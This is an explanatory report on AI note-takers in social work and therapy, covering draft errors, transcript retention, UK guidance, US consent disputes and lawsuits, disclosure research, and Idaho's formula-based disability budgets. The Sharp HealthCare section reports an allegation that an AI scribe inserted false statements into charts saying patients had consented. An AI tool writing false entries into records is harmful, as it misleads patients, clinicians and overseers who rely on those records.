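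Nobody in the study reported errors in their own finished records, but several worried about errors in their colleagues' records. Both accounts can be sincere, since workers would have corrected any mistakes they noticed, but either some workers missed errors in their own records or the worries about colleagues were unfounded. The pattern suggests that workers overrate their own checking, or at least that their confidence is a poor guide to how well they check.

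Councils and suppliers told the researchers that the social worker is responsible for checking and correcting the draft, and the workers accepted this as part of their professional ethics. The Institute concluded, as quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, that the tools create "new mechanisms for people's experiences to be misrepresented" in official records. Some managers were making careful checking harder. One wanted to see whether workers could make two home visits a day instead of one, and Bruff heard of others who set a minimum number of people to see each week. If a manager has already filled the saved time with extra visits, the worker has to find the 36 minutes elsewhere.

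The study also found no agreement on when the tools are suitable. Some councils ban them from statutory work, while Dumfries and Galloway ran its first pilot in adult support and protection, partly because that work is statutory and complex. Some police forces forbid them in meetings with social workers and children because they doubt the tools' accuracy.

### How often the errors happen

Thirty-nine interviews can show that a kind of error exists and how it comes about, but not how common it is, because the interviewees were mostly people who already used the tools, they described the cases they remembered, and nobody compared their notes with the recordings. Bruff says it is hard to tell how often the errors occur, because each council does its own evaluation and most measure time saved. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* quotes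 the Institute as calling current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch".

The best measurement from 2025, the LSE research on case notes, found that AI summaries described men's and women's needs differently. This is good evidence that summarising can skew a record, but the research did not measure how often AI notes of live conversations invent or omit facts. A rate from hospital consultations would not apply directly either, because a doctor's appointment is shorter and more structured than an hour-long home visit with the television on.

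The missing error rate matters a good deal, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Dumfries and Galloway has about 300 regular users. If each made ten notes a week and one draft in 200 contained a serious error, there would be 15 bad drafts a week. Even if workers caught nine out of ten, nearly 80 serious errors would enter people's files each year. At one draft in 2,000, the total would be about eight. The interviews are consistent with either rate.

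A council could estimate how often its signed notes contain serious errors before it deletes the audio and transcripts. It would draw, say, 300 signed notes at random and have someone compare each with its transcript, listening to the audio where the wording looked doubtful. At 40 minutes a note, this would take 200 hours. If the reviewer found no serious errors, the council could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, though 1% of 3,000 notes a week is still 30. The council would learn much more about accuracy this way than by asking staff how much time they save, and it could repeat the exercise whenever the supplier changed the model.

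Dumfries and Galloway already has first-line managers review AI-assisted records, partly to make sure that the notes are personal to the child or family and don't look as though AI wrote them. Avoiding stock phrases is a good aim, but editing out odd prose also removes a clue that AI was used. In Victoria, a lawyer spotted ChatGPT's involvement only because the prose was odd. A line on the note stating that an AI tool drafted it, and which one, would be a more reliable sign of AI use.

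### Ninety days of evidence for a lifetime's record

Morgan has said publicly that Beam automatically deletes Dumfries and Galloway's transcripts after a maximum of 90 days. The council can ask for earlier deletion, even as soon as the note is finished. Morgan uses "recording", "record" and "transcript" more or less interchangeably, so it isn't certain that the audio, the transcript and the unedited draft are all deleted on the same day. Magic Notes lets each organisation choose its own period, so another council's could be much shorter or longer. A period agreed with Beam doesn't apply when a worker uses a general assistant such as Copilot outside any official pilot, which Bruff calls "shadow adoption".

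The note is kept for much longer. English regulations from 2010 require councils to keep the case record of a looked-after child, meaning one in the council's care, until the 75th anniversary of the child's birth. Scottish retention periods also run to decades. If an English council adopted the 90-day rule, a note about a five-year-old in care would outlast the evidence behind it by nearly 70 years.

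Ninety days would not have helped Ruth either, because the transcript of her March visit would have gone by the end of June.

There are still strong reasons to delete recordings. Data protection law forbids organisations to keep personal data for longer than they need it. A recording of a home visit can also capture people who never agreed to be part of a case, such as a sibling in the next room. If someone lives with a violent partner, a leaked verbatim account of what she told the social worker could put her in danger. Some children are uneasy about being recorded because they associate it with police interviews, and they may talk only if the council promises to delete the recording soon.

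Social workers often don't know where their recordings go. They told the Institute that data protection was their biggest worry, but they left it to their council and the supplier. When a listener at the webinar asked whether staff could trust that suppliers weren't training AI on the recordings, Morgan answered, "the short answer is probably no". Morgan was speaking off the cuff, not stating Beam's policy, but was in charge of the service. Deleting the recordings would prevent suppliers from misusing them later.

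The case for keeping transcripts starts with who reads the files. Morgan describes a child's file as the record of a life, which the child may return to read as an adult, and expects people to find a fuller account there since the council adopted Magic Notes. But they will find only the edited note. If it says they "presented as settled" on a day they remember as the worst of their childhood, they can't check it against what they said at the time. A court deciding where a child should live has a similar problem. Bruff asks how much weight a judge should give an AI-assisted record compared with one a worker wrote unaided, and without the transcript a judge has little basis for deciding.

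Deletion is only partly comparable to the older practice, which its defenders can cite, of social workers usually discarding their handwritten notes after typing them up. Those workers had been in the room and had chosen every word of the typed version. Software now determines much of the wording, and the worker may approve it in two minutes.

Councils don't have to choose between deleting everything and keeping everything. The table compares four possible rules.

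| What the council keeps | What someone could check later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the signed note, once the worker has signed it off | Nothing about the AI's part | Any error the worker missed becomes permanent |
| Audio and transcript for 90 days | Points that a client or manager raises quickly | Harm often comes to light later |
| Transcript until the time for a challenge has passed | Whether the summary matched the transcript | The council holds a private conversation for a year or much longer |
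| Unedited draft, edits, template and version for as long as the note | Whether the software or the worker introduced a statement | No record of what the client said |

Keeping audio until sign-off protects privacy best, but only the worker can use the recording to check the note. Its value depends almost entirely on whether the worker listens again before signing, and the interviews suggest that many don't.

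A rule to keep the transcript until the time for challenge has passed does not set a single retention period, because the time depends on the type of challenge. England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman normally expects a complaint within 12 months of the person learning of the problem. A personal injury claim generally has a three-year limit, which for a child usually starts at 18, so a council would have to keep the transcript of a visit to a four-year-old for 17 years. The rule could work for adults' complaints if the period starts with the decision rather than the visit. Even then, nobody in March knew that an assessor would rely on Ruth's note in August. The council would need to keep every transcript long enough to cover the next assessment, or have the system postpone deletion whenever someone uses a note.

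The unedited draft is better suited to long retention. It is short, mostly repeats what is in the signed note, and shows who wrote what, which was the most troublesome question in Victoria. But it also preserves the AI's mistakes. A draft with an invented suicide risk would stay in the archive for decades, and a hurried reader might take it for a finding. The council would have to store drafts apart from the main file and mark them as unverified.

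On balance, it is sensible to keep the draft, the edits, the template and the version number for as long as the note is kept, and to delete the audio and transcript on a fixed date unless someone objects to the note, the client comes to harm or a court case begins. An objection can prevent the deletion only if it arrives in time, and the simplest way to get objections earlier is to send the client the note well before the deletion date. Ruth knew what she had said about the stairs, so she or her daughter could have corrected the record with one phone call in April, while the transcript still existed.

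### Guidance on checking and responsibility

Until late 2026, social workers had to put together their own rules from several sources. The British Association of Social Workers (BASW) issued its first practice guidance on AI in 2025. Its head of policy, Luke Geoghegan, said the guidance was for practitioners who were encountering AI but knew little about it, and that councils had "no uniform or standard approach". Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias* reports that the guidance warned about hallucinations, bias and tools that lack context. A government working group on social workers' workload had also looked at AI, but the Department for Education's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* explains that the group produced no AI resources for children's social care because the technology was changing so quickly.

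The regulators rely mainly on existing duties, such as the duty to keep records that show how the worker reached a decision. *Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice* (2025), a literature review from England's regulator, Social Work England, calls for transparency and accountability, and for employers, developers, social workers and people with experience of services to work together from design through to evaluation. The duty to record reasons is a good basis for a complaint about a note that has too little detail. It is less useful for finding out how the software affected a decision, since a worker can record reasons that are honest but mistaken, as Ruth's manager would have done.

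Scotland's regulator, the SSSC, is blunter. Its *Five key principles for the responsible use of AI* (2026) tells care staff to be open about using AI, to check what it generates and never to make it their only source of information. It adds, "AI is not responsible for your actions and decisions, you are." It also tells staff to report inaccuracies to their manager straight away, which may be the most useful instruction for an audit trail. If a worker reports an invented suicide risk as well as correcting it in the client's notes, the council can look for the same fault in other people's notes.

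On 20 November 2026 the two departments responsible for social care in England jointly published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (Department for Education, 2026) and a quick guide for practitioners. The guidance is mainly for councils, but the departments intend its principles to apply to other social care providers. The government's announcement, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026), calls the guidance a "single national reference point" and lists governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight among its key principles. Most of the announcement is about saving time, with figures from a pilot in Swindon.

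The guidance is non-statutory. A council doesn't break the law merely by ignoring it, and the guidance can't by itself create a legal duty to keep a transcript or a draft. But an ombudsman or a court may ask why a council departed from national guidance, and a council without a good answer will look careless. Councils can now compare local rules with a national text. Islington Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* (2026), a chapter the council added to its procedures in May, is an example of such local rules.

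Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker at the Department for Education, said at the launch that organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting" the use of AI. This is a welcome shift in emphasis from telling workers that they alone are responsible. A social worker can reasonably answer for reading a draft before signing it, but does not control the deletion period, the examples behind the template, the number of visits in a day or the supplier's decision to change the model. Those are the employer's choices, and they largely determine whether the worker can check a draft carefully and whether anyone can examine that check afterwards.

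Care companies have separate advice. In September 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) told them that a member of care staff must review any care plan written with AI for accuracy. The public evidently expects this too, since carers in the experiment by Meers and colleagues rated the process far worse when nobody was said to have checked the AI summary. Neither the advice nor this expectation specifies what a proper check involves, and the Institute's interviewees would have disagreed about that.

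The November guidance doesn't cover Scotland. At the February webinar, Morgan expected a national framework for AI in health and social care to be published on 16 March. In August it was still in preparation, and McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace (2026) sent health boards and councils *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. They acknowledge that several councils already use AI scribes in social work, ask for human oversight of decisions that affect people, and want every organisation to be clear about who is responsible for identifying AI risks. They also tell organisations to consider contractual liability with their suppliers. A council could use the same contract to settle how long the supplier keeps old versions of its templates and whether it will hand over drafts after a death.

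The Institute had also recommended that councils enter their note-takers in the UK government's public register of algorithmic tools. A judge or a family could then see that a council uses Magic Notes, but not whether Magic Notes wrote the page they were reading.

### The courts

The Institute warned that social workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for the software's errors. Professional Social Work reported the warning in February but gave no example of a worker who had been sued or disciplined. For now the warning is a prediction, like those the lawyers made about inquests.

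However, courts are beginning to ask about AI in evidence. In November 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil court procedure in England and Wales, recommended a new declaration in which witnesses of fact would state that any AI used to prepare their statement had not "generated or influenced its substantive content". Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026) describes this as the most contentious part of the consultation. The definition of generating content is broad and includes unintended changes made by an AI tool, so a worker who let an AI note-taker redraft a statement probably could not sign the declaration.

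The proposal would change the Civil Procedure Rules, which would apply if Ruth sued the council for negligence. Family courts have their own rules, so the change would not automatically cover a social worker's statement in a case about removing a child. Even in Ruth's case, it might miss the problem. The March worker could write a statement without AI, take the facts from the signed note, and make the declaration in good faith. The judge would then read, in the worker's own words, that Ruth was independent on the stairs, with no sign that a summary had left out her daughter.

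## Telling clients about AI note-takers: the dispute in American mental health care

The dispute over AI note-takers in American mental health care is about what clients are told before the software starts recording, whereas the British argument has mostly been about who checks the draft. A therapy client may say things they have told nobody else. Nicole Alvarez, a technology policy analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Your mental health provider might be secretly tracking sessions with AI*, warns that a record of such things can count against a person in a custody dispute, an immigration case or a job application.

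### What Kaiser told patients and staff

Kaiser Permanente, a large health care organisation, announced in 2024 that it was introducing Abridge, an AI note-taker. The tool is now available in 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices. Kaiser requires clinicians, including therapists, to get the patient's consent before using it. But several of them told the news organisation American Community Media that the consent process doesn't cover how Kaiser handles the recording, where and for how long it is stored, or who has access to it.

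The clinicians say they couldn't get answers either, so they could hardly have filled in these gaps. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker in Oakland, asked Kaiser's representatives about privacy safeguards in a series of meetings. She recalls them replying that Kaiser complied with the law and that its technical experts had vetted the tool. Ligia Pacheco, a psychiatric social worker in Southern California, also asked for an explanation and says Kaiser refused to give one. One of her colleagues raised concerns with a supervisor, who called it unprofessional to share personal beliefs about AI at work.

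Kaiser told American Community Media in an emailed statement that it records nobody without their knowledge and consent, stores recordings for no longer than 14 days, and doesn't use the data to train AI models. It also said that its processing meets its own privacy standards and those of HIPAA, the federal law on health information. Brian Hoberman, chief information officer of Kaiser's Northern California medical group, had earlier said that patients and doctors received the tool well.

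Both accounts could be true. Kaiser may well have a 14-day limit and a consent rule while its therapists know too little to answer a client's questions. But the limit takes only one short sentence to explain, and Kaiser gave it to a reporter, while the social workers say they asked for such facts and got only assurances or a refusal. Kaiser's reply also leaves questions open, such as whether the transcript and the unedited draft are deleted with the audio.

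The article relies on a handful of critics, so it can't show how common their experience is. Marcucci-Morris sits on a union bargaining committee, so she has an interest in presenting Kaiser's management unfavourably. But Kaiser could answer much of her complaint by showing staff the relevant terms of its contract with Abridge.

She also describes pressure on workers. As a union steward, she represents colleagues under investigation for late notes, and she says managers often recommend Abridge to them to save time and avoid further discipline. A therapist in that position would find it hard to offer a client a neutral choice. Patients often hear that the tool will reduce their doctor's burnout and free up time for the doctor's family, so refusing can feel unkind. Pacheco faced similar pressure as a patient when her doctor announced the app without asking permission. After a moment, she refused.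 The doctor stopped the recording but seemed uncomfortable, and Pacheco later changed doctors.

### An iPad in a private practice

A therapist in private practice chooses AI note-taking software without a legal or technical department to consult, and usually pays between $19 and $99 a month for it. NPR's *Therapists are using AI to take notes* describes Molly Quinn, a librarian in Arkansas who had seen the same therapist for two years. When the therapist mentioned trying an AI tool, Quinn asked for time to research it, because she wanted to know whether her words would stay on the device or go to a company's servers. Halfway through the session, she noticed that the therapist wasn't taking notes and that a propped-up iPad was recording her. She kept talking but cancelled her next appointment. The therapist offered to stop using the tool, but Quinn had lost trust and found another therapist.

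Berries, which sells an AI note-taker, told NPR that it deletes audio immediately, keeps transcripts on HIPAA-compliant servers in the United States, and doesn't train its models on therapy sessions. Deleting the audio immediately is good for privacy, but a client who hears "we delete the recording" may not realize that the company still has a near-verbatim transcript. To avoid this misunderstanding, therapists should mention the transcript too.

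Kym Tolson, a therapist who sees Virginia clients online, says she explains the recording in detail beforehand and tells them it is optional. Her notes now take about two minutes per client instead of 15 to 20. This is one enthusiast's account of her own practice, but it suggests that a therapist can be open about the tool and still save most of the time spent on notes.

### Four acts that often pass for one

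Quinn's therapist mentioned the tool but recorded her before she had agreed. Pacheco's doctor respected a refusal without ever having asked. These cases involve four separate acts that protect different things, though people tend to discuss them all as "consent".

| Act | What it protects | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a tool is present | The client's chance to ask questions and choose their words | The client may have no say in the matter |
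| Consent to recording | The client's control over a private conversation and, in some states, the legality of the recording | A later reader won't know that AI drafted the note |
| Disclosure in the file that AI drafted the note | Later readers, who know to look for the software's errors, and a client who wants a correction | It does nothing for a client who didn't want to be recorded |
| An offer to refuse without losing service | The client's freedom to say no | Staff may make refusal awkward in practice |

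*How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences* (Gerke and Simon, 2025) uses an invented case to show how giving patients a written option to refuse can fail. A patient, XY, declines the recording on a form that promises normal care either way. At the clinic, an assistant remarks that most patients consent, and the doctor says they now rely on the tool and asks whether XY has a specific concern. XY gives in. XY had planned to ask whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms were causing some new symptoms, but now says there are no further questions.

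The note could match the audio word for word and still mislead the next doctor, because XY never asked the question. No edit history or saved transcript would reveal the omission. A record that XY first refused and then agreed might at least prompt someone to ask what XY was worried about.

American law covers these acts unevenly. Gerke and Simon conclude that the doctrine of informed consent probably doesn't oblige doctors to disclose a note-taker, because it concerns the risks of a treatment, and software that only writes up the visit is not a treatment. Recording laws fill part of the gap. More than a dozen states require everyone in a conversation to agree to a recording, according to a legal overview on Mondaq, which recommends asking each time and including any relatives in the room. It adds that a client may withdraw consent partway through, and the provider must then decide what to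 do with the part already recorded. These laws apply to the recording, so a clinic can obey them without marking the note as AI-drafted.

### The consent statement in the Sharp lawsuit

Jose Saucedo, a patient in San Diego, says he learned from his medical notes that a clinic had recorded him. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) sets out the allegations in Saucedo's proposed class action. Sharp HealthCare began using Abridge in April 2025, and Saucedo visited one of its clinics in July. According to the complaint, Abridge automatically inserted statements into patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when this had not happened. Saucedo says that when he contacted the clinic, it apologised, acknowledged the recording and told him the file could stay on the supplier's servers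 for about a month.

California requires all parties to agree before anyone records a confidential conversation. Saucedo's lawyers estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. He wants damages and an order against using the tool without proper consent. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* notes that he also wants his own records amended. Sharp said it could not comment on pending litigation. The case was still open in April 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*, and the allegations had not been proved.

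If the software works as the complaint alleges, the consent statements are almost useless as evidence. A record helps to show that something happened only if the record would probably have looked different otherwise. Suppose clinicians ask for consent at 900 of 1,000 visits and the software adds the statement to every note. A reader who sees the statement should still think there is a 90% chance that someone asked, the same as before reading the note.

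Now suppose that clinicians enter the statement themselves, in 95% of the visits where they asked and 5% of those where they didn't. That would produce 855 true statements and five false ones, so a reader could be more than 99% confident that any one statement is true. The 140 notes without a statement would be informative too, because in 95 of them nobody had asked.

An automatic statement also hides the problem from managers, because a search of the files would show perfect compliance. Clinicians who sign such a note adopt a sentence they may not have noticed. Those who did ask can't use their notes to prove they followed the rules, since everyone's notes look the same. And a reader who finds that one routine sentence is false has reason to doubt the others, such as a line saying that the therapist discussed the risk of suicide.

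The audio may not settle the dispute either. A clinician who follows California law asks before recording, so a lawful recording may not include the question and answer. The client may also be unable to obtain the recording. The AMA's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that in 2026 a Washington State judge held that a patient had no right to exam-room audio, which the judge compared to handwritten notes. The ruling doesn't bind California courts, but it is one of the first in the country on the question.

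A more useful consent record would start blank, and the worker would enter who asked, when, what explanation they gave and what the client answered, including any refusal. Repeating the question just after the recording starts would put the answer in the transcript too. EMARKETER notes that Abridge's website gives clinicians a script for asking, but that doesn't show that anyone read it aloud.

Later lawsuits raise a different problem: patients knew about the tool but allegedly did not know what happened to their words. On 8 April 2026, patients sued two more Californian providers over the alleged use of Abridge without consent, according to TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*. By November the complaints had become more detailed. National Law Review's *AI in the Exam Room* describes a proposed class action against Allegheny Health Network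 in Pennsylvania. The plaintiff says patients were told about the AI tool, but not that their conversations would go to Abridge or that the company could keep them for commercial purposes. On 20 November a mother made similar claims against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio and also alleged that the supplier used the visits to improve its models, according to National Law Review's *The Doctor Is In … and So Is the AI*.

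A supplier's use of the recordings can affect whether making them was lawful. In August 2026 a federal court in California let several claims proceed against Otter.ai, whose software takes notes in online meetings. Otter argued that it was merely the host's recording tool. The court disagreed because the plaintiffs allege that Otter keeps the recordings and trains its own models on them. National Law Review's *Invited Participant or Third-Party Eavesdropper?* identifies this as the main difference between Otter and a tool that only returns a transcript. The ruling was preliminary, so the court took the plaintiffs' facts as given. Even so, it suggests that Kaiser's social workers were asking reasonable questions for clinicians to raise.

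### Illinois's law and the professional guidance

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025), which took effect on 1 August 2025, is best known for restricting therapy by chatbots, but it also covers AI note-takers. If a licensed professional records or transcribes a session and uses AI to help with the notes, the client must first be told in writing that AI will be used and for what specific purpose, and must then consent.

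The Illinois General Assembly defined consent as a written agreement, which may be electronic, that is specific, informed and freely given. The client can revoke it at any time. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI among unrelated matters doesn't count, and neither does an agreement obtained by deception. A professional who breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. In Illinois, Quinn's therapist would have needed her written agreement before the iPad started recording. A written agreement is also much better evidence than a sentence added by software, because the client takes part in making it.

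The Act has gaps. Its list of required disclosures omits storage, access and retention, although a court might decide that consent without those facts isn't "informed". It doesn't require the file to show that AI drafted the note, or expressly promise the same service to a client who refuses. It excludes physicians, so a psychiatrist can record a session without following these rules, but a social worker can't. Because the consent rule applies to recorded or transcribed sessions, it appears not to cover a therapist who dictates a summary to an AI tool afterwards.

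The Act also holds the professional fully responsible for how the system uses data, but a worker can't meet that responsibility without knowing what the supplier does. Professional guidance has the same weakness. In October 2026, the profession's regulator in Ontario, the Ontario College of Social Workers and Social Service Workers (OCSWSSW), answered questions from its members. OCSWSSW's *AI* (2026) tells them that the existing standards apply whatever technology they use, and that identifying and addressing its risks is their "sole responsibility". The College doesn't recommend tools or give technical advice. This may work for someone in private practice who can compare suppliers and turn them down, but it would be little help to an employee in the position Marcucci-Morris describes.

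The College of Physiotherapists of Ontario (2025) gives more practical advice. It tells physiotherapists to explain how an AI note-taker works, what data it collects and how they will keep the information secure, and then to ask whether the patient is comfortable with it.

A University of Texas at Austin survey of 1,179 social workers in the United States, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026, found that nearly two-thirds used AI in their current role. Two-thirds said the profession's most pressing AI need was ethical guidelines, stronger client protections and more training. University at Buffalo's *UB study looks at the current state of ethically balancing AI* (2026) describes the professional bodies as slow to respond. The National Association of Social Workers says one of its working groups has since recommended extra guidance on applying the code of ethics to AI. Some of the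 most specific advice currently comes from the trade magazine Social Work Today, which recommends that social workers find out and disclose how long a tool stores identifying information, who receives or buys it, and how the supplier protects it.

### How people respond to more detail

Employers may worry that clients will refuse if they hear all this, and some evidence supports that worry. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, studied a pilot at a large health centre in New York. They observed and interviewed 18 clinicians, and 103 patients with experience of such tools completed an hour-long survey. Given a brief explanation, 84 of the patients (81.6%) agreed to the note-taker, but only 57 (55.3%) agreed when given details about the AI features, data storage and the company's involvement.

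If the same 103 people answered both times, as the figures suggest, at least 27 of the 84 who said yes to the short version (almost a third) changed their minds. Their agreement would then have depended on details the short version left out. At least 96% of the patients rated how the audio is used, where it goes and who can access it as important to their decision.

The percentages don't apply directly to therapy. Most of the patients were graduates, all spoke English, and the clinicians worked in general medicine and other physical specialties. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two explanations, and agreeing in a survey is easier to reverse than agreeing in front of a doctor. Therapy clients might well be more reluctant, because 35% of the patients said they would censor themselves about mental health if the tool was running, and 51.5% said the same about illicit activity.

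By contrast, Lawrence and colleagues cite a study of Kaiser's Californian system in which fewer than 0.5% of patients refused when there was a standard notice, such as a sign or a verbal explanation. Those patients may have been comfortable, but a sign is easy to miss, and one of the New York doctors asked who wants to say no to their doctor's face. The low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that patients understood what they were accepting. The evidence would be stronger if Kaiser also reported what patients could recall about storage and access a week later.

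People may also trust a worker less for disclosing AI use. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, tested this across tasks ranging from written communication to art, and with people in various roles, including supervisors and professors. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, those who disclosed AI use were trusted less, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The researchers attribute this to a sense that using AI is a less legitimate way to do the work. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it mandatory prevented the loss of trust, according to the paper's highlights. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology, but it didn't disappear.

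However, people lose even more trust if others later expose their AI use than if they disclose it themselves, according to the University of Arizona. If a therapist would lose twice as much trust through exposure as through disclosure, keeping quiet would still lose less trust on average whenever the chance of being found out is below one half. A line disclosing AI use in every AI-assisted note would raise that chance a good deal, at least for clients who read their notes, as Saucedo did.

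None of this research tested therapists and their clients, and a client who has known a therapist for years may react differently from a stranger in an experiment. The effect also varies with the setting. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reviews the research on disclosure and reports similar losses for news but mixed results in advertising. In the news experiment *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), detailed disclosures lowered readers' trust but one-line disclosures didn't, and readers wanted the detail available on demand. A short spoken explanation backed by a fuller page might work for therapy too, if the short version includes the facts most likely to change someone's mind. If those facts appear only on the fuller page, more clients will agree for the same reason that more did with the brief explanation in New York.

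Meers and colleagues provide the best evidence from social care. They recruited 1,127 carers in England through an online panel, excluded 25 who failed an attention check, and randomly gave the others one of three accounts of a social worker assessing a man or woman called Alex. The social worker either typed notes, checked and corrected an AI summary, or used an AI summary unchecked. On a five-point scale, carers rated respect for Alex's privacy at an average of 3.96 with typed notes, 3.38 with the checked summary and 3.01 with the unchecked one. They rated typed notes and the checked summary about equally on whether they gave enough information for a fair decision. Checking the summary therefore seems to reassure people about its accuracy, but much less about privacy.

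The experiment didn't compare telling Alex about the software with saying nothing. Its transparency scores, 3.63 for typed notes and 3.65 for the checked summary, may be high partly because the carers knew exactly what the social worker was doing. Many carers wrote that they wanted Alex to have a chance to consent, and some wanted Alex to get a copy of the summary automatically and be able to correct it.

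### Which tools to mention

Social workers use software with some AI in it all day, including spellcheckers, calendars and email. One reasonable objection to disclosure is that if they announced every tool, clients would soon stop listening and miss the one announcement that mattered. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist who worked on the New York study, told NPR that people already scroll through consent forms without reading them. Asking can also cause alarm, as one doctor in that study found when patients wondered why they needed to be asked. To many workers, a note-taker seems as ordinary as a calendar. It "looks like something that is benign", Laura Groshong of the Clinical Social Work Association told Social Work Today, though she thinks there are concerns.

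The objection to disclosure holds for spellcheckers but not for note-takers. Unlike a calendar, an AI note-taker records a private conversation and selects which parts of it the next worker will read, and that worker may use the note to set someone's hours of care. Illinois draws the line in roughly the right place. It treats scheduling and billing as administrative support that needs no special notice, but requires written consent when AI helps write notes from a recorded session. A rule for human services could be slightly wider and cover any tool whose output goes into a file that someone else may rely on, including tools used for the therapist's dictated summary. For a tool that only tidies up a worker's text, a line in the file would be enough.

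Telling clients about the note-taker need not take long. Ruth's social worker could have said: "I'd like an app to record us and draft my notes. The company keeps the recording for up to 90 days. Colleagues may use the notes to decide what help you get. You can say no, and I'll write them by hand." At normal speaking speed this takes less than 20 seconds, compared with the 13 minutes or more that Tolson saves on each client. It would take longer if the client had questions, needed an interpreter or was hard of hearing. Some carers doubted whether vulnerable people can consent at all. Illinois lets a legally authorised representative decide for the client, but if a client with dementia has no such representative, the worker would probably do better to leave the app off.

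## Disability support cut by formula in Idaho and Arkansas

In Idaho and Arkansas, software calculated how much support disabled people received, whereas an AI note-taker affects support indirectly, through a note that someone else reads later. Idaho used a spreadsheet that added and subtracted dollar amounts, and Arkansas used a rule-based program that sorted people into groups. Neither tool was a language model, and an expert could check either by hand, but officials still could not tell people why they had lost money or hours of care.

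Both states ran programmes under Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, that pay for help at home so that disabled people can stay out of institutions. The clients who sued relied largely on due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, which includes a notice specific enough to let them contest the decision.

### Idaho's secret spreadsheet

*Memorandum Decision and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016), the main ruling in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, describes how the budget tool worked. Once a year an assessor visited the client, ticked boxes on a form of about six pages, and typed the answers into a computer. The software started from a fixed sum, called the constant, and raised or lowered it with each answer. For a client known as K.C., the constant was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87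 for her living situation, which brought the total to $30,167.94 before other answers changed it. The final figure capped the cost of her services for the year.

In July 2011 Idaho changed the constant, the variables and their weights in its budget formula, and many budgets fell. That year's notices gave the new amount but no reason for the drop, according to Midpage, a legal research service. The clients' lawyer described some of the cuts to a US Senate committee in *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (Eppink, 2023). Matthew S.'s budget fell from $52,000 to $34,000, although the state's assessor had noted that he would lose skills and independence with fewer services. Christie Mathwig, who lived in an area prone to wildfires and could not evacuate without help, faced a 21% cut that would have ended her 24-hour assistance.

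Eppink wrote to the state health department to ask how it turned answers into budgets. The department's lawyers replied that the system was a trade secret. Thirteen clients then sued, and within a few weeks a judge ordered the department to hand the system over. The system was a fairly basic Excel spreadsheet with the formulas in hidden cells. The department had written the formulas itself, so it had no supplier's product to protect.

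The formulas alone did not explain the cuts. K.C. could now see that her age reduced her budget by $3,190.68, but not why. Eppink's team questioned the employee who had devised the formulas, the head of the disability bureau and others, and each said someone else could explain them. The team eventually paid three experts more than $40,000 to work them out.

### The data behind the budgets

The department had derived its formulas from a statistical prediction of what clients would spend, based on their past spending and assessments. It began with 3,512 client records from 2009 and 2010 and threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. In about 30% of the rest, the Medicaid number matched nothing in the state's systems. One record listed a budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records. The court put the loss at 66%, apparently counting from what remained after the first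 discard. The loss was 79% of the original 3,512 records.

The department argued that the final sample was still statistically significant. But a large sample reduces only random error and doesn't correct for records that are missing for a systematic reason. One region was substantially underrepresented because its record-keeping had changed. Judge B. Lynn Winmill also reasoned that so many known errors suggested there were others not yet found.

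Department staff estimated that the tool gave inadequate budgets to between 10% and 15% of clients, or 360 to 540 people in a programme of about 3,600. The department answered that the average client spent less than the budget allowed. That may be true, but it doesn't help clients whose budgets were too small. Before the department abolished human review of budgets, reviewers raised 62% of those they examined. People with the worst budgets were probably the most likely to seek a review, so this isn't an error rate for the whole programme, but it should still have prompted a check. The department never counted how many clients had too little, and it did not recalculate the tool every year as it knew it should. A manager testified that lawyers had advised against testing or improving the tool during the case.

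### What due process required

Winmill ruled in March 2016 that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating due process. The appeals process couldn't make up for this. Managers could raise a budget only for the client's "health and safety", a phrase nobody had defined, and they gave no reasons when they refused. Almost 39% of clients had no legal guardian or conservator to help them. Hearing officers couldn't change a budget, much as Australia's aged care assessors can't replace the algorithm's result.

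The case also involved secrecy about a commercial test booklet used for part of each assessment. The assessor scored everyday tasks in the booklet and copied the totals by hand onto worksheets. A difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Clients could look at specific questions and scores but could not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing, because the publisher said that copying would cost it money and let people prepare for the test. Winmill found that the clients' need to challenge errors outweighed the publisher's concerns, and suggested releasing only the scoring pages and worksheets, under a protective order. That seems a sensible approach to trade secrecy more generally, because a client needs their own answers and the rules that turned them into a result, and a court can usually provide those without giving the whole product to competitors.

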